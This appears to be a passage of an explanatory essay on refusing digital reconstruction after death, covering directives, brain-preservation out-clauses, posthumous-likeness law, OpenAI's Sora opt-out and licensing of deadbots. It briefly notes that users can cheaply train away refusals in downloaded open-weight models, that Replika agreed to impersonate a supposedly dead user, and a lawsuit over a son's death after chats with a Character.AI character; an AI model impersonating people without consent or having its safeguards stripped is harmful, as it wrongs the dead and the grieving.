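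Finally, somebody has to carry out the directive, including any deletions. Franz Kafka wanted his unfinished works destroyed, but they weren't. Terry Pratchett's unfinished novels were destroyed as he wished, when a steamroller crushed the hard disk that held them. The person responsible needs a list of accounts, access to them and some money, and shouldn't be a relative who would like to have the deadbot.

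### Refusing with conditions

An unconditional refusal is easy to understand and obey, but people who would welcome a good revival give up the chance of one. A conditional directive keeps some of that chance by allowing revival if certain safeguards are in place.

As before, let B be the value of the hope of benevolent revival, C the danger from careless reconstructors, and *q* the share of C that comes from reconstructors who would obey. An unconditional directive changes the value of the bet by *q* × C − B. If a fraction *k* of the benevolent hope would survive the conditions, a conditional directive changes it by

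*q* × C − (1 − *k*) × B.

Suppose B is 1, C is 2 and *q* is 25 per cent. The unconditional directive then loses 0.5, while a conditional one that keeps nine tenths of the hope gains 0.4. That gain shrinks if careless companies can pretend to meet the conditions, and it falls to zero if their pretence cuts *q* to 5 per cent.

An obvious condition is that the revived person must have a guaranteed way to end the revival, because otherwise they could be trapped. This is hard to guarantee in writing. A company that keeps a backup can start the person again, so the exit has to delete every copy. If the company can edit the mind, it can also remove the wish to leave. A cautious reconstructor might want to require a week's reflection before anyone uses the exit, but a mind running at 10,000 times normal speed would experience that week as about 192 years, so any waiting period has to be measured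 in time as the revived person experiences it.

Reconstructors must also be able to check a condition before they start. They can check "only where the law treats digital minds as persons", but not "only if I would be happy". It also helps to give reasons, because readers can apply them to technologies the writer could not have foreseen. For example, the writer might explain that she fears being unable to leave.

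### A sample clause

A short directive might read:

> 1. Nobody may make a system that produces new speech, writing, images or behaviour as if it were me, whatever records or memories they use. My family may keep and play genuine recordings.
> 2. Nobody may create a conscious mind modelled on me, whether or not they think it would be me, unless an independent body first confirms that the mind could end its existence and delete every copy whenever it chose, and that nobody could copy it or change its wishes without its free agreement.
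> 3. No model of me can give permission on my behalf.
> 4. Within six months of my death, my friend Ruth must delete the accounts and files on the attached list. She may enforce this directive and spend up to £5,000 from my estate on doing so. My relatives cannot waive it.
> 5. Paragraph 1 ends 70 years after my death. Paragraph 2 has no end date.
> 6. I withdraw any earlier permission that conflicts with this directive. Anyone in doubt must not proceed. I am refusing because I fear that someone might trap me, copy me or put words in my mouth.

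The clause is weak partly because nobody has a reliable test for consciousness. After 70 years, a company could call its system an unconscious imitation and claim that neither ban applied. Extending paragraph 2 to any mind that *might* be conscious would close this gap, but a cautious reader might then apply it to every chatbot.

The independent body doesn't exist, and an abusive state could set up one that it controls. Paragraph 1 might also forbid satire or a documentary, because it lacks the public-interest exception that Harbinja and colleagues would allow. Ruth may die before the writer. The list will omit any account the writer opens after making it. Companies may dispute the withdrawal in paragraph 6, since it is unsettled whether people can revoke consent to a digital duplicate.

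Paragraph 4 also conflicts with paragraph 2. If Ruth deletes everything on the list, a benevolent reconstructor who meets all the conditions may have too little data to work with. Someone who wants a conditional revival would have to leave an encrypted archive with a custodian and accept the risk that the custodian mishandles it.

Putting the clause in a will doesn't make it binding either. Harbinja and colleagues note that the law generally doesn't enforce personal wishes in wills, such as a wish for cremation.

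### An out-clause for preserved brains

A preserved brain usually has a single custodian, who can destroy it. Several hundred people worldwide have chosen preservation, and thousands more have signed up, according to epocrates' *1 in 4 doctors say brain preservation after death could work* (2026). The opening post of *Can we decrease the risk of worse-than-death outcomes following brain preservation?* proposes an "out-clause". Before preservation, clients would list the circumstances in which they want it to end, for example if a malevolent dictator's army is about to take over the world. If one of these arose, the custodian would remove them from storage before anybody could revive them.

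The trigger is hard to define. People already disagree about whether dangerous AI is imminent, so one custodian might act on the word "imminent" at once and another might never act on it. A participant in the discussion warned that a custodian could misread the instructions, and that ambiguity makes corruption easier. A company short of money, for example, might decide that the terrible future had arrived because it suited the company to think so. This participant was still about 65 per cent sure that more precise instructions would do more good than harm. Another pointed out that after thousands of years, people might be unable to read them.

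A client could instead ask the custodian to act on probabilities, using the break-even ratio. If a hostile revival would be ten times as bad as a good one would be good, the custodian should destroy the brain once a hostile revival is more than a tenth as likely as a good one. In many cases, this would end the client's chance of living again while a good revival was still much more likely than a hostile one. Few custodians would be comfortable destroying a brain based on a forecast.

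The custodian may also be unable to act. An AI could take over too quickly for anyone to respond, or a new law could forbid the destruction. For the out-clause to work, the custodian must notice the danger, understand the instruction, be legally free to follow it, and finish in time. If each step has an 80 per cent chance of success and the steps are independent, the out-clause would work about 41 per cent of the time.

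The client might also have changed their mind. One participant imagined a future that had suffered a nuclear war but in which everybody was telekinetic, and asked how anyone could leave instructions for a world they had never seriously considered. Another preferred deferment to death, saying that if the world looks bad, the custodian should keep waiting because it may improve. Deferment preserves the hope of revival in a better world, but it doesn't protect against somebody seizing the brain.

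Another objection, about informed consent, is that the out-clause resembles assisted suicide for someone who is neither dying nor in pain and has only a vague idea of the future they are refusing. One reply was that knowing the probabilities should be enough. The objector answered that nobody knows them, which is true, but people who agree to preservation don't know them either.

Existing paperwork is little help. In the *Cryopreservation Membership Agreement Addendum* of Alcor, an American cryonics organisation, members choose whether to preserve the whole body or only the head, and say what should happen if no brain tissue survives. The form has no place for revival conditions or an out-clause. *Has anyone had weird experiences with Alcor* describes a customer who wanted to set objective conditions under which Alcor should not preserve their remains. Alcor's version gave its board "sole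 and absolute authority" to decide whether the conditions applied. Those conditions concerned physical damage at the time of death, which is far easier to judge than whether a terrible future is coming.

### Can a reconstruction consent?

Suppose a widower builds a chatbot of his wife although she had refused to allow it, and it tells him that she has changed her mind. He chose the language model, wrote the description of her and can restart the conversation as often as he likes. If each attempt independently has a 5 per cent chance of ending in agreement, the chance that at least one of 100 does is 1 − 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or more than 99 per cent. Spitale and Germani discuss the danger of such "puppetry", in which a user makes a bot say things the real person would never have agreed to.

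The AI video of Chris Pelkey shows how unreliable a reconstruction's statements can be, even when its maker means well. The avatar told the Arizona court that it was "a true representation" of Pelkey, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026). His sister, Stacey Wales, said at a Harvard event that she had tried to include only what she was sure he would say. *‘Digital resurrection’ leaves legal, moral questions to the living* (O’Grady, 2026) reports that Wales avoided having the avatar forgive the killer because she didn't know whether her brother would have. But the avatar said "I believe in forgiveness", which a listener could easily take as forgiving the killer. An appeals court has since thrown out the sentence because the video wasn't reliable, according to CBS News' *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video* (2026).

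A conscious revival, which remains hypothetical, would raise a different problem because the revived person would have a stake in what happened next. If she wanted to go on living, shutting her down to honour her directive would be wrong. Similarly, a patient whom doctors resuscitate against her instructions may be glad to be alive. Nobody would then stop her heart, but her gladness doesn't show that the doctors were entitled to ignore her. Later consent can therefore justify continuing a revival without excusing whoever started it. If it did excuse them, a reconstructor could ignore any refusal and design the revived person to be grateful.

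A revived person's refusal deserves more weight than her agreement. A maker who wants to keep her running has a motive to produce agreement but not refusal, so a refusal is likely to be her own. However, a deadbot that begs for deletion may only be generating statistically likely text. Independent experts could make her agreement more credible by building the reconstruction themselves from unedited records, but doing so would violate the directive.

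### Why consent may not be enough

Even genuine consent from the living person may not settle how others should use an AI version of them. Shi and DiFranzo object that consent sets what is authorized when the system is created, but the system may later change models, pass to relatives or reach a much wider audience. Michael Bommer, who was dying of cancer, clearly consented when he worked with the company Eternos on an interactive version of himself and recorded 300 phrases for its voice. But Eternos could replace the underlying models after his death, and his wife was unsure whether she would use the AI version.

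Shi and DiFranzo propose *relational authority*, in which authority is shared among the people represented, those whose records went into the system, the provider and the audience. Anyone with a plausible claim could demand a review. For instance, a sister might be able to have her own messages removed from her brother's bot but not shut the bot down. The provider would have to preserve the disputed material, say on what authority the bot was running and explain its decision.

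They also examined the public documents of 93 products, including memorial sites, deadbots, AI versions of pets and general tools for cloning voices or personalities. Fifty-three of the products relied on the word of whoever uploaded the material, and 82 gave little information about consent or authority. Only one researcher coded the documents, and the companies may have controls they don't disclose. Still, a company that relies on the uploader's word could easily build a deadbot of someone who had refused.

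The argument is stronger against permissions than against refusals, because a permission can go out of date when the system changes, while there is no system to change if everyone obeys a refusal. Relational authority could weaken a refusal by making it one claim among several, but it shouldn't weaken the refusal much, because relatives can keep their photographs and messages without making the dead woman say anything new.

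### Why obey the dead?

It isn't obvious that the wishes of the dead should bind anyone. On the Epicurean view, a dead woman no longer exists and can't feel anything, so a deadbot can't harm her.

One reply is that people can be harmed without feeling it. If a man's friends despise him, his life is going worse than he thinks, even if he never finds out. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that some interests outlive the people who had them. If a woman spent her life guarding her privacy, publishing her diary defeats that interest whether it happens the day before she dies or the day after.

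George Pitcher, another philosopher, held that an event after a person's death can harm the living person she once was. The later event doesn't change the life she lived, but it makes it true that her hopes were going to fail. In the same way, if a bridge collapses next year, it is already true that this is its last full year.

A second reason to respect such wishes is that doing so benefits the living. People can write more freely to a partner or confide in a therapist if they trust others to keep their secrets after they die. This reason holds even if Epicurus was right that the dead can't be harmed, but it covers only breaches that the living might hear about, not a deadbot that a man builds in secret and never mentions.

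Harbinja and colleagues base their clause on autonomy and describe the alternative as a kind of "forced immortality". They also consider the objections that laws against disturbing graves may exist more for the surviving family than for the dead, and that control by the dead could restrict history and new forms of expression. Readers would have lost *The Trial*, for example, if Max Brod had obeyed his friend Kafka. The dead also vastly outnumber the living, who would have little freedom if they had to respect every wish anyone ever had. These are good objections to letting the dead control how others write about them, but they are weaker against a refusal of deadbots, which leaves letters and diaries available to historians.

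The dispute about posthumous harm matters less if the revived person would be conscious. If the revived person would be the original, their refusal concerns their own future, like a patient's refusal of an operation, and anyone who overrides it wrongs someone who can feel the result. If the revived person would be someone new, the directive has less authority, because one person can't decide alone whether another should exist. But reconstructors would still have a duty not to create a person and then mistreat them, even if the original had consented.

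## What the law enforces after death

People may have good reasons to obey a dead person's do-not-reconstruct directive, but it has legal force only if somebody can enforce it. Legislators wrote the relevant laws with advertisements, films and deepfakes in mind. They cover imitations that companies can already make, and none of the laws compared here mentions conscious revival.

### A lawsuit over a deadbot

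Suppose the woman who signed the sample directive lived in England and made her friend Ruth the executor of her will. After her death, her brother sends ten years of her messages to a company, which builds him a chatbot that writes like her. Only he uses it. A year later, the company clones her face and voice from his videos of her and uses them in an online advertisement. Ruth wants to stop both the chatbot and the advertisement.

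Ruth can sue only on rights that the estate owns or that the law gives to executors. The directive names her as its enforcer, but a private document can't impose duties on people who never agreed to it. She also can't sue for defamation or under data protection law, because English law doesn't recognise defamation of the dead and data protection law covers only living people.

| Basis for Ruth's claim | Whom she can sue | How long it lasts | What she might win |
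|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright in the messages | The brother and the company | 70 years after death | An order to stop copying and delete the files; damages |
| False attribution of a piece of writing | Whoever publishes it as the woman's work | 20 years after death | An order to stop; damages |
| A condition attached to a gift in the will | The brother | Until he has received the gift | He loses the gift |
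| A promise the company made while the woman was alive | The company | As long as the contract provides | An order to keep the promise; damages |

Copyright is the woman's best claim against the chatbot. She owns the copyright in every message she wrote, even though the messages are on her brother's phone. He may reread them, but sending them to the company makes new copies. If he inherits the copyright, he can copy the messages as he likes, so she should leave it to Ruth in her will.

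But copyright protects only the wording. Anyone may imitate the woman's opinions, habits and style. If her brother writes a long description of her from memory and gives it to a language model, he has made a sideload without infringing her copyright.

Ruth may find the advertisement just as hard to stop. England has no general right to control the use of one's face or voice. Celebrities sometimes win claims against advertisers for *passing off*, or falsely suggesting their endorsement, but they need a reputation with commercial value, which most people don't have.

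### Why a will binds heirs but not strangers

A will distributes what somebody owned. Executors who accept the job have a legal duty to carry out the will, and heirs can take them to court if they don't. An heir can accept a gift with its conditions or turn it down. A company that already has a dead woman's data receives nothing under her will and has promised nothing, so the will gives a court no grounds to order the company to act. Similarly, a man can leave his house to his niece, but he can't use his will to stop the neighbours from painting a picture of it.

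The woman could have left her brother £20,000 on condition that he made no chatbot of her. He would have less reason to comply once he had the money, so it would be better for trustees to pay it in yearly instalments. She could also have asked friends and companies to sign a promise not to model her, which her executor could enforce. But she couldn't have signed a contract with every company that might one day obtain her messages.

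Green's *Who owns our digital afterlife?* reports that British solicitors and barristers have told Edina Harbinja they can't advise clients properly on these matters because they risk liability. Legislation in December 2025 formally recognised digital assets as property in England and Wales, which helps people who inherit cryptocurrency. But Harbinja doesn't want to treat personal messages and AI recreations as property, because that would be like treating the person as a commodity.

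Harbinja is co-leading a European Law Institute project to draft a model law on the subject. Under its proposals, heirs would get access to a dead person's personal material unless that person had decided otherwise. A refusal would have some legal weight, but if someone left no instructions, their heirs would get the raw material for a deadbot. German heirs already have this access because, as Green reports, the court in the 15-year-old girl's case held that Facebook's terms of service can't override inheritance law.

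### Robin Williams's 25 years

If the law treats a likeness as property, a person's instructions can indirectly affect what strangers do with it. The actor Robin Williams left the rights to his name, signature, photograph and likeness to a charity, the Windfall Foundation. His trust restricts the use of his likeness until August 2039, 25 years after his death.

The foundation has to respect this restriction because it received the rights on those terms. Advertisers have to respect the foundation's refusal because California lets whoever owns the rights to a dead celebrity's likeness sue anyone who uses it commercially without permission. That right lasts for 70 years after death, so the foundation could license a digital Williams from 2039, when the restriction ends, until 2084.

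The restriction hasn't kept AI imitations of Williams off the internet. In October 2025, his daughter Zelda publicly asked people to stop sending her AI videos of him. Many such videos come from fans with no product to sell, and suing them one by one would be expensive and probably futile.

Most people can't copy this arrangement, because California gives the right only to people whose identity had commercial value when they died or gained it because of their death. A murder victim who becomes famous might qualify, but the woman in the example would have no such right to leave to Ruth.

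### Who is protected, and for how long

In most of the United States, claims for defamation and most claims for invasion of privacy end at death. The main exception is the *right of publicity*, which protects people against unauthorised commercial use of their name, likeness or voice and continues after death in many states. *Is This Real?* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, describes a growing number of state laws that add civil or criminal liability for AI impersonation.

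| Law and status | Whom it protects | What it covers | Duration after death | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Civil Rights Law section 50-f (in force since 2021, amended in December 2025) | Performers and people whose identity has commercial value, if they lived in the state when they died | Commercial use of name, voice and likeness; digital replicas of performers | 40 years | News, satire, documentaries, biography |
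| California, AB 1836 (in force since January 2025) | People whose identity has commercial value | Realistic replicas of voice or likeness in films, videos and sound recordings | 70 years | News, satire, documentaries, biography |
| Tennessee, ELVIS Act (in force since July 2024) | Everyone | Name, photograph, voice and likeness | 10 years, then for as long as someone uses the identity commercially | News, satire and other speech the US Constitution protects |
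| United States, NO FAKES bill (reintroduced in April 2025) | Everyone | Realistic replicas of voice or visual likeness | 10 years, renewable up to 70 | News, satire, documentaries, biography |
| Denmark, copyright bill (introduced in October 2026) | Everyone | Realistic imitations of appearance, voice and movement that someone shares with the public | 50 years | Satire and social criticism, unless they are dangerous misinformation |
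| England and Wales (no special law) | People with a commercial reputation; authors | False endorsement; copying of a person's writings | 70 years for copyright | Quotation, parody, news reporting |
| China, Civil Code (in force since 2021) | Everyone | Likeness, name, reputation and privacy, with similar protection for voice | While a close relative is alive | News reporting and other public-interest uses |

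New York's original rule on digital replicas covered only a dead performer's replica in a scripted film or a live musical performance. Film producers could avoid liability by stating conspicuously in the credits that nobody had authorised the replica. The December 2025 amendment strengthened the requirement to get consent from heirs or executors. California's AB 1836 sets minimum damages of $10,000, which gives an estate a reason to sue even when it can't prove a financial loss.

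Tennessee's law and the federal NO FAKES bill cover everyone, but they protect people who refuse all replicas less well than they seem to. In Tennessee, after the first ten years, the right lapses if nobody uses the person's identity commercially for two years. A family that honours a woman's wish to stay out of commerce will therefore lose the right that protects her. NO FAKES would create a similar problem, because heirs could renew the right only by showing recent authorised public use. A film star's heirs could do this by releasing old recordings, but most families have nothing to release. The bill will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

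China's rules are broader in some respects. The Civil Code generally forbids making or publishing someone's likeness without consent. If someone infringes a dead person's likeness or privacy, the spouse, children and parents can sue, or other close relatives if none of these survive. Qiao Renliang's parents would therefore have had standing to sue over the avatar his fans made. Since January 2023, companies that offer face or voice editing have also had to tell users to get separate consent from the person whose features they edit.

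The Chinese rules would still do little for the woman in the example. Ruth is a friend, so she couldn't sue. If the woman left no spouse, parent or child, her brother, who commissioned the deadbot, would be the person entitled to defend her likeness.

### Denmark's bill and the problem with labels

Culture minister Zenia Stampe introduced the Danish bill on 8 October 2026 and hopes it will take effect at the New Year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). The bill is behind schedule, as the European Parliament's research service had expected in January that the changes would enter into force in July (EPRS, 2026). The European Commission sent Denmark comments on the plan in February, according to IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026).

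The *Draft act amending the Copyright Act*, an earlier version that Denmark sent to the EU, would bar anyone from sharing a realistic digital imitation of a person's physical characteristics with the public without that person's consent. The protection would cover foreigners as well as Danes, and a claimant wouldn't have to prove that anyone meant harm. The ministry extended the protection past death partly because imitations of the dead can offend their survivors.

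The draft relies on civil courts and online platforms for enforcement. According to the law firm Lindahl's *Denmark takes a stand against deepfakes*, a court could order a company to recall, destroy or take down an imitation, but the person wronged has to bring the case and there is no criminal penalty. EPRS adds that people could use the EU's existing procedures for illegal content to get platforms to remove imitations, which would be quicker than a lawsuit.

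Satire would remain legal unless it is misinformation that poses serious dangers to others, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). Stampe told B.T. that the line would be difficult to draw and that this would be up to the courts. The Netherlands may follow Denmark. *The Dutch and Danish proposals for legislation on deepfakes* (Visser, 2026) compares the Danish plan with one by Dutch MP Rosemarijn Dral.

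The draft leaves a large gap in protection for someone who refuses a deadbot. It counts an imitation as realistic only if people might mistake it for the real person, so a clearly labelled imitation would probably be legal. The *Draft act* notes that EU law requires companies to disclose deepfakes from August 2026, so a law-abiding deadbot company would label its product anyway. A label addresses the concern that the public might be fooled, but the woman objected to anyone putting words in her mouth at all.

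### The Arizona video

The AI video of Chris Pelkey shows that a label may achieve little. According to Bot Mutiny, the avatar began by saying that it was a version of Pelkey recreated through AI. On appeal, the prosecution and Pelkey's relatives argued that the video was clearly credited to his sister (Mealey's, *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal*, 2026). Nobody in the courtroom had reason to think that Pelkey had recorded it.

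The judge, Todd Lang, nevertheless spoke as if he had heard from Pelkey. He told the family that they had wanted the maximum sentence but had let Pelkey speak from his heart as they saw it, and added, "I didn't hear him asking for the maximum sentence." Lang then imposed the maximum of 10.5 years, although the prosecution had asked for nine, according to PetaPixel's *Slain Man’s AI-Generated Avatar Delivered a First-of-its-Kind Victim Statement in Court* (2025).

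On 30 September 2026, the appeals court upheld the conviction but sent the case back for a new sentence. It found that the trial court had made a "fundamental error" in relying on the video, O'Grady reports. The video had seemed legally safe at the time. Arizona lets victims give impact statements in any digital format, the family's lawyer told News-Press NOW. Maura Grossman, a professor who studies AI in court cases, saw no major legal or ethical problem, partly because the audience was a judge rather than a jury, according to WBHM's *After an Arizona man was shot, an AI video of him addresses*.

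Gabriel Horcasitas, the man who killed Pelkey, won a new sentencing hearing. He could appeal because the avatar video had affected his own sentence, but Pelkey had no comparable claim. If Pelkey had left a directive against such videos, the people best placed to enforce it would have been the relatives who made this one. The new hearing also does not affect the avatar itself.

### The gap between likeness and mind

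The brother's chatbot has no face or voice, it advertises nothing, and nobody else sees it. None of the American laws in the table forbids it, and neither NO FAKES nor the Danish bill would. Tennessee's law also applies to software whose main purpose is to produce people's photographs, voices or likenesses without permission, but a text-only chatbot produces none of these.

These laws are meant to stop people from deceiving the public or profiting from someone else's fame, so they protect the features by which strangers recognise a person. A reviver would need information about how the person thought. The law protects a person's voice more than their messages, although ten years of messages reveal far more of this information than a cloned voice does.

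American courts have occasionally treated identity as more than a face or voice. In 1992, a federal appeals court let the game-show host Vanna White pursue a claim against Samsung over an advertisement that showed a robot in a blonde wig turning letters on a board. But White was alive and famous, and Samsung was using the robot to sell video recorders. The case is therefore of little help to the estate of an unknown woman whose brother talks to a chatbot version of her at home.

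A few legal systems protect more than a dead person's likeness. China also protects their privacy, which might cover a text model built from intimate messages. Denmark already makes it a crime to disclose someone's private communications without justification, and the *Draft act* notes that this applies to the dead too. The Danish law could help if the brother published her letters, but probably not if he kept the chatbot to himself.

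German courts recognise a right of personality that continues after death and can restrict even a portrayal made only of words. In 1971, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court let stand a ban on Klaus Mann's novel *Mephisto* because its unflattering main character was recognisably based on the late actor Gustaf Gründgens. A court might restrict a text chatbot that degrades a dead person on the same ground. But such a broad right can also suppress serious work. The ban kept a serious novel about an artist's dealings with the Nazis from readers until a publisher defied it ten years later.

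Legislators could close the gap by banning private models too. Police would have to search grieving people's computers to enforce the ban, and most of what they found would be harmless. It seems more reasonable to leave private writing alone and regulate the companies that sell deadbots, but anyone with a downloaded model could then avoid the rule.

If conscious revival becomes possible, someone who revived a person on a private server and never shared the result with the public wouldn't breach the Danish draft, however badly they treated the mind they had made. Laws against torture protect human beings, and it is an open question whether they would cover a digital mind.

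### Free speech in the United States

The First Amendment's protection of free speech would limit any broader ban by an American legislature. People may write biographies and novels about real people without permission. In 2016, a federal appeals court rejected a lawsuit by Jeffrey Sarver, a soldier who said that the main character of the film *The Hurt Locker* was based on him. The court held that using California's right of publicity to punish the filmmakers would violate the Constitution.

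Close copies sold for profit get less free-speech protection. In 2001, California's Supreme Court ruled against an artist who sold T-shirts bearing his drawing of the Three Stooges, a comedy act whose members were all dead. The court held that he had not added enough of his own to transform their likeness into something new. A company that sells concerts by a digital Elvis Presley would probably lose too, while a studio that hires an actor to play Presley is legally safe.

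A text chatbot is harder to classify. It generates new sentences, which looks transformative, but the customer pays for it because it resembles one particular person. Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's output is speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at an early stage of a lawsuit, that Character.AI's output was protected speech. The plaintiff was a mother whose son had died after long conversations with one of the company's characters.

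The brother's own description of his sister is plainly speech, whatever the status of the chatbot's replies. A law that forbade him to write it or show it to friends would almost certainly fail in court. A law that stopped companies from selling interactive replicas of people who had refused them would have a better chance, especially if it exempted satire, news and history. The American laws in the table contain such exceptions largely because courts might otherwise strike the laws down. In 2025, a federal judge struck down a California law against election deepfakes on free speech grounds.

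### Can a directive last for centuries?

Most of these protections end within 70 years of death. Legislators mainly wanted to spare relatives and protect the market for a star's image, and both reasons weaken with time. In the *Mephisto* litigation, Germany's highest civil court held that the need for protection shrinks as the memory of the dead person fades. That reasoning suits deadbots but not revival, which may become possible only after no one remembers the person.

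The woman could try to extend her protection by leaving money in trust to sue reconstructors. English law generally limits private trusts to 125 years, and English courts are reluctant to enforce a trust with a purpose but no human beneficiary. Some American states allow trusts to last for centuries or forever. But the trustees would still need a legal right to enforce, and centuries later the copyright in her messages would have expired.

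Legal instructions can occasionally survive that long. Benjamin Franklin, who died in 1790, left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia to lend to young craftsmen, and told them to spend the last of the money after 200 years. Both funds survived, and by 1990 they held more than $6 million in total. Their managers changed how they used the money when there were few craftsmen left of the kind Franklin had in mind. The cities also stood to gain from maintaining the funds, whereas nobody would profit from enforcing a dead woman's refusal to be reconstructed in 2300.

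A prohibition also has to be enforced without a break, because a reconstructor who already has the data needs only one lapse. As an illustration, if the courts have an assumed 95 per cent chance of continuing to enforce it in each decade, and the decades are independent, the prohibition has a 77 per cent chance of lasting 50 years but only a 21 per cent chance of lasting 300. This calculation leaves out the possibility that someone moves the data to a country whose courts never recognised the directive.

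A legal system in the distant future might still protect a digitally revived person. If it treated conscious digital minds as persons, it would forbid people to imprison or torture her, whether or not her will had survived, and she could go to court in her own name. Someone outside would probably have to find her first, since a captor who controls everything she sees and hears is unlikely to let her contact a lawyer.

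## Restricting who can reconstruct people

Most people will die without deleting their records or writing a directive. They would still be safe if nobody who meant them harm could reconstruct them. A reconstructor needs traces, an AI model, computing power and a machine to keep the result running, and other people can refuse to supply any of these. Some controls of this kind already apply to deadbots, but controls on conscious revival have only been proposed.

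### Guarding the traces

Archives, platforms and executors hold much of what people leave behind when they die. The law could require them to ask why someone wants private material, and to refuse anyone who plans to model a dead person without permission. Courts and data protection authorities could enforce these requirements against institutions.

Cunneen, Anand-Finn and colleagues (2025), in *From bones to bytes*, expect a market in dead people's data and compare it to the "resurrection trade" of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, when thieves dug up corpses and sold them to medical researchers. A Dublin professor told his students that the law could not punish them if they took only the body, but that taking even a stocking with it was "a hanging matter". Britain's Anatomy Act of 1832 undercut the thieves by licensing anatomists and giving them a legal supply, mostly the unclaimed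 bodies of the poor.

Cunneen and colleagues propose a data-donor card, on which people could offer their data for use after death, trustees to look after the data, and a right to have one's digital twin erased. Donated data might satisfy companies that need records in bulk, just as any corpse could serve an anatomist, but it wouldn't satisfy someone who wants revenge and needs a particular person's records. A thief can also sell one stolen archive to any number of buyers, whereas grave robbers had to dig up a new body for every sale.

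An archive can make theft harder by encrypting private papers and dividing the key among five trustees, so that any three can open the files while two learn nothing. If each trustee has an independent 10 per cent chance of betraying the dead person, the chance that at least three do is about 0.9 per cent. But a government that can arrest all five will get the key. Rules for archives also don't cover the copies that friends, thieves and AI developers already have.

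### The rise and fall of Sora's opt-out

A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can see what users ask for, so it can refuse to imitate a real person without permission. Companies mostly write and enforce their own rules on this. Spitale and Germani report that since the Project December affair, OpenAI's policy has required a label on any AI that simulates a private individual. Other companies may be less strict. In a small test by van Kempen and colleagues, ChatGPT refused to impersonate a supposedly dead user, but Replika agreed.

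OpenAI's video app Sora is the best-documented case of a company changing its rules on the dead under pressure. *Sora 2 is here* (OpenAI, 2025), published on 30 September, introduced a model that generates realistic video with matching speech. Living users could decide whether others could put them in videos, but this choice did not extend to the dead, and users made fake footage of Princess Diana, Kurt Cobain and Malcolm X, according to Michigan Public (2025).

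About a week later, an OpenAI spokesperson said that representatives of "recently deceased" public figures could ask the company not to use their likeness. Axios' *OpenAI's Sora deepfakes of Robin Williams, George Carlin spark outrage* (2025) notes that OpenAI didn't say what counted as recent. Videos of Michael Jackson, dead for 16 years, and Martin Luther King Jr., dead for 57, were already circulating.

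In mid-October, OpenAI paused videos of King after his daughter Bernice objected. In a joint statement with his estate, quoted by Fortune (2025), the company said that public figures and their families "should ultimately have control over how their likeness is used". It again offered estates an opt-out, this time without mentioning how recent the death had to be. MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025) describes stronger safeguards against copying living people's voices and likenesses without their express consent, but estates still had to ask for removal. This default treats families' silence as permission, which is odd if families should have control.

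An opt-out also leaves families to discover the problem. George Carlin's daughter wrote on Bluesky that trying to combat AI videos of her father was overwhelming, and Axios reports that she was getting emails about them every day. *Forgiveness Before Permission*, a law review comment, argues that the opt-out came after much of the damage. The OECD's *Families Condemn OpenAI Sora for AI-Generated Deepfake Videos of Deceased Celebrities* (2025) classifies the episode as an AI incident that caused emotional harm. The opt-out was offered for public figures, so it's unclear what the executor of a woman who wasn't well known could have requested.

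The app closed within seven months. OpenAI wanted to narrow its focus and free up computing power, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), so the closure was not a victory for the families. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* lists closing dates of 26 April 2026 for the app and 24 September for the interface that let other companies' software use the model. OpenAI promises to delete users' data permanently, but it can't delete videos saved or posted elsewhere. *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator, civil society critiques lack of redress* (Field, 2026) covers complaints that the closure did nothing for people still suffering the effects.

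Sora itself may return. In October 2026, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* first reported talks between OpenAI and a start-up that makes AI video for film-makers. According to a Chinese account of the report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026), the start-up would adapt the model and sell it as software or a service, but the two sides hadn't settled whether the start-up would get the weights. Because an opt-out is one company's promise about one product, families may have to make their requests again unless a sale contract passes them on.

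### Recognising the person

A company that wants to honour every refusal has to detect videos that imitate the people who refused. Suppose users request a million videos a day, and 1,000 of them depict such people. A filter that catches 99 per cent of these would still let through ten a day. If it also wrongly blocks 0.1 per cent of the other videos, it will block 999 permitted videos a day, slightly more than the 990 it blocks correctly. A more lenient filter would block fewer permitted videos but let more forbidden ones through. The company must also keep a small amount of data about the face of everyone who refused, because the filter needs it to recognise them.

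Text reconstructions are harder to police. A widower who wants a chatbot of his wife Helen can describe her habits, opinions and jokes, and call her Anna. The model has no way to determine whether Anna is dead, alive or fictional. A company could ban all detailed role-play, but this would also stop novelists from using the model to draft dialogue and therapists from using it to rehearse difficult conversations.

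### Models that anyone can download

These controls work only while the model stays on the company's servers, where the company can refuse a request, close an account or quickly change the model. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it themselves avoids all these controls, and can also train away the model's refusals, often at little cost.

When OpenAI cut off Project December, the site switched to its own models. Today, an operator who is cut off can download a much better model than the one OpenAI withdrew.

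A government could order developers to remove personal data before they release a model's weights. This would make it harder to imitate a prolific commenter from a username alone. It wouldn't stop anybody from making a sideload, because the user supplies the description of the person and the model needs only a general ability to play a character. A developer probably couldn't remove that ability without ruining the model for ordinary writing.

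A government could also forbid the release of the most capable models. The ban would have to come before the release, since nobody can recall the copies afterward, and it would deprive researchers and small companies of useful tools. That harm seems too great to justify a ban just to prevent deadbots. A ban would be much easier to justify if open models ever became able to revive a conscious person.

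### Licensing deadbots and retiring them

Legislators could require deadbot companies to hold a licence. To keep it, a company might have to verify that the subject gave permission, check a register of refusals, record which data it used and shut the bot down under certain conditions. A regulator could fine companies, withdraw their licences and order app stores and payment firms to stop serving unlicensed deadbot companies.

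Researchers disagree about what the checks should establish. Spitale and Germani report that Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska favour *mutual consent*, in which the dead person agreed to provide the data and the survivor agrees to use the bot. Lindemann would treat deadbots as experimental therapeutic devices, and makers would have to show that the devices are safe and effective before wide use. Lindemann's test protects mourners, but someone who fears reconstruction needs the consent check, because a bot could pass Lindemann's test even if the person it imitates had refused.

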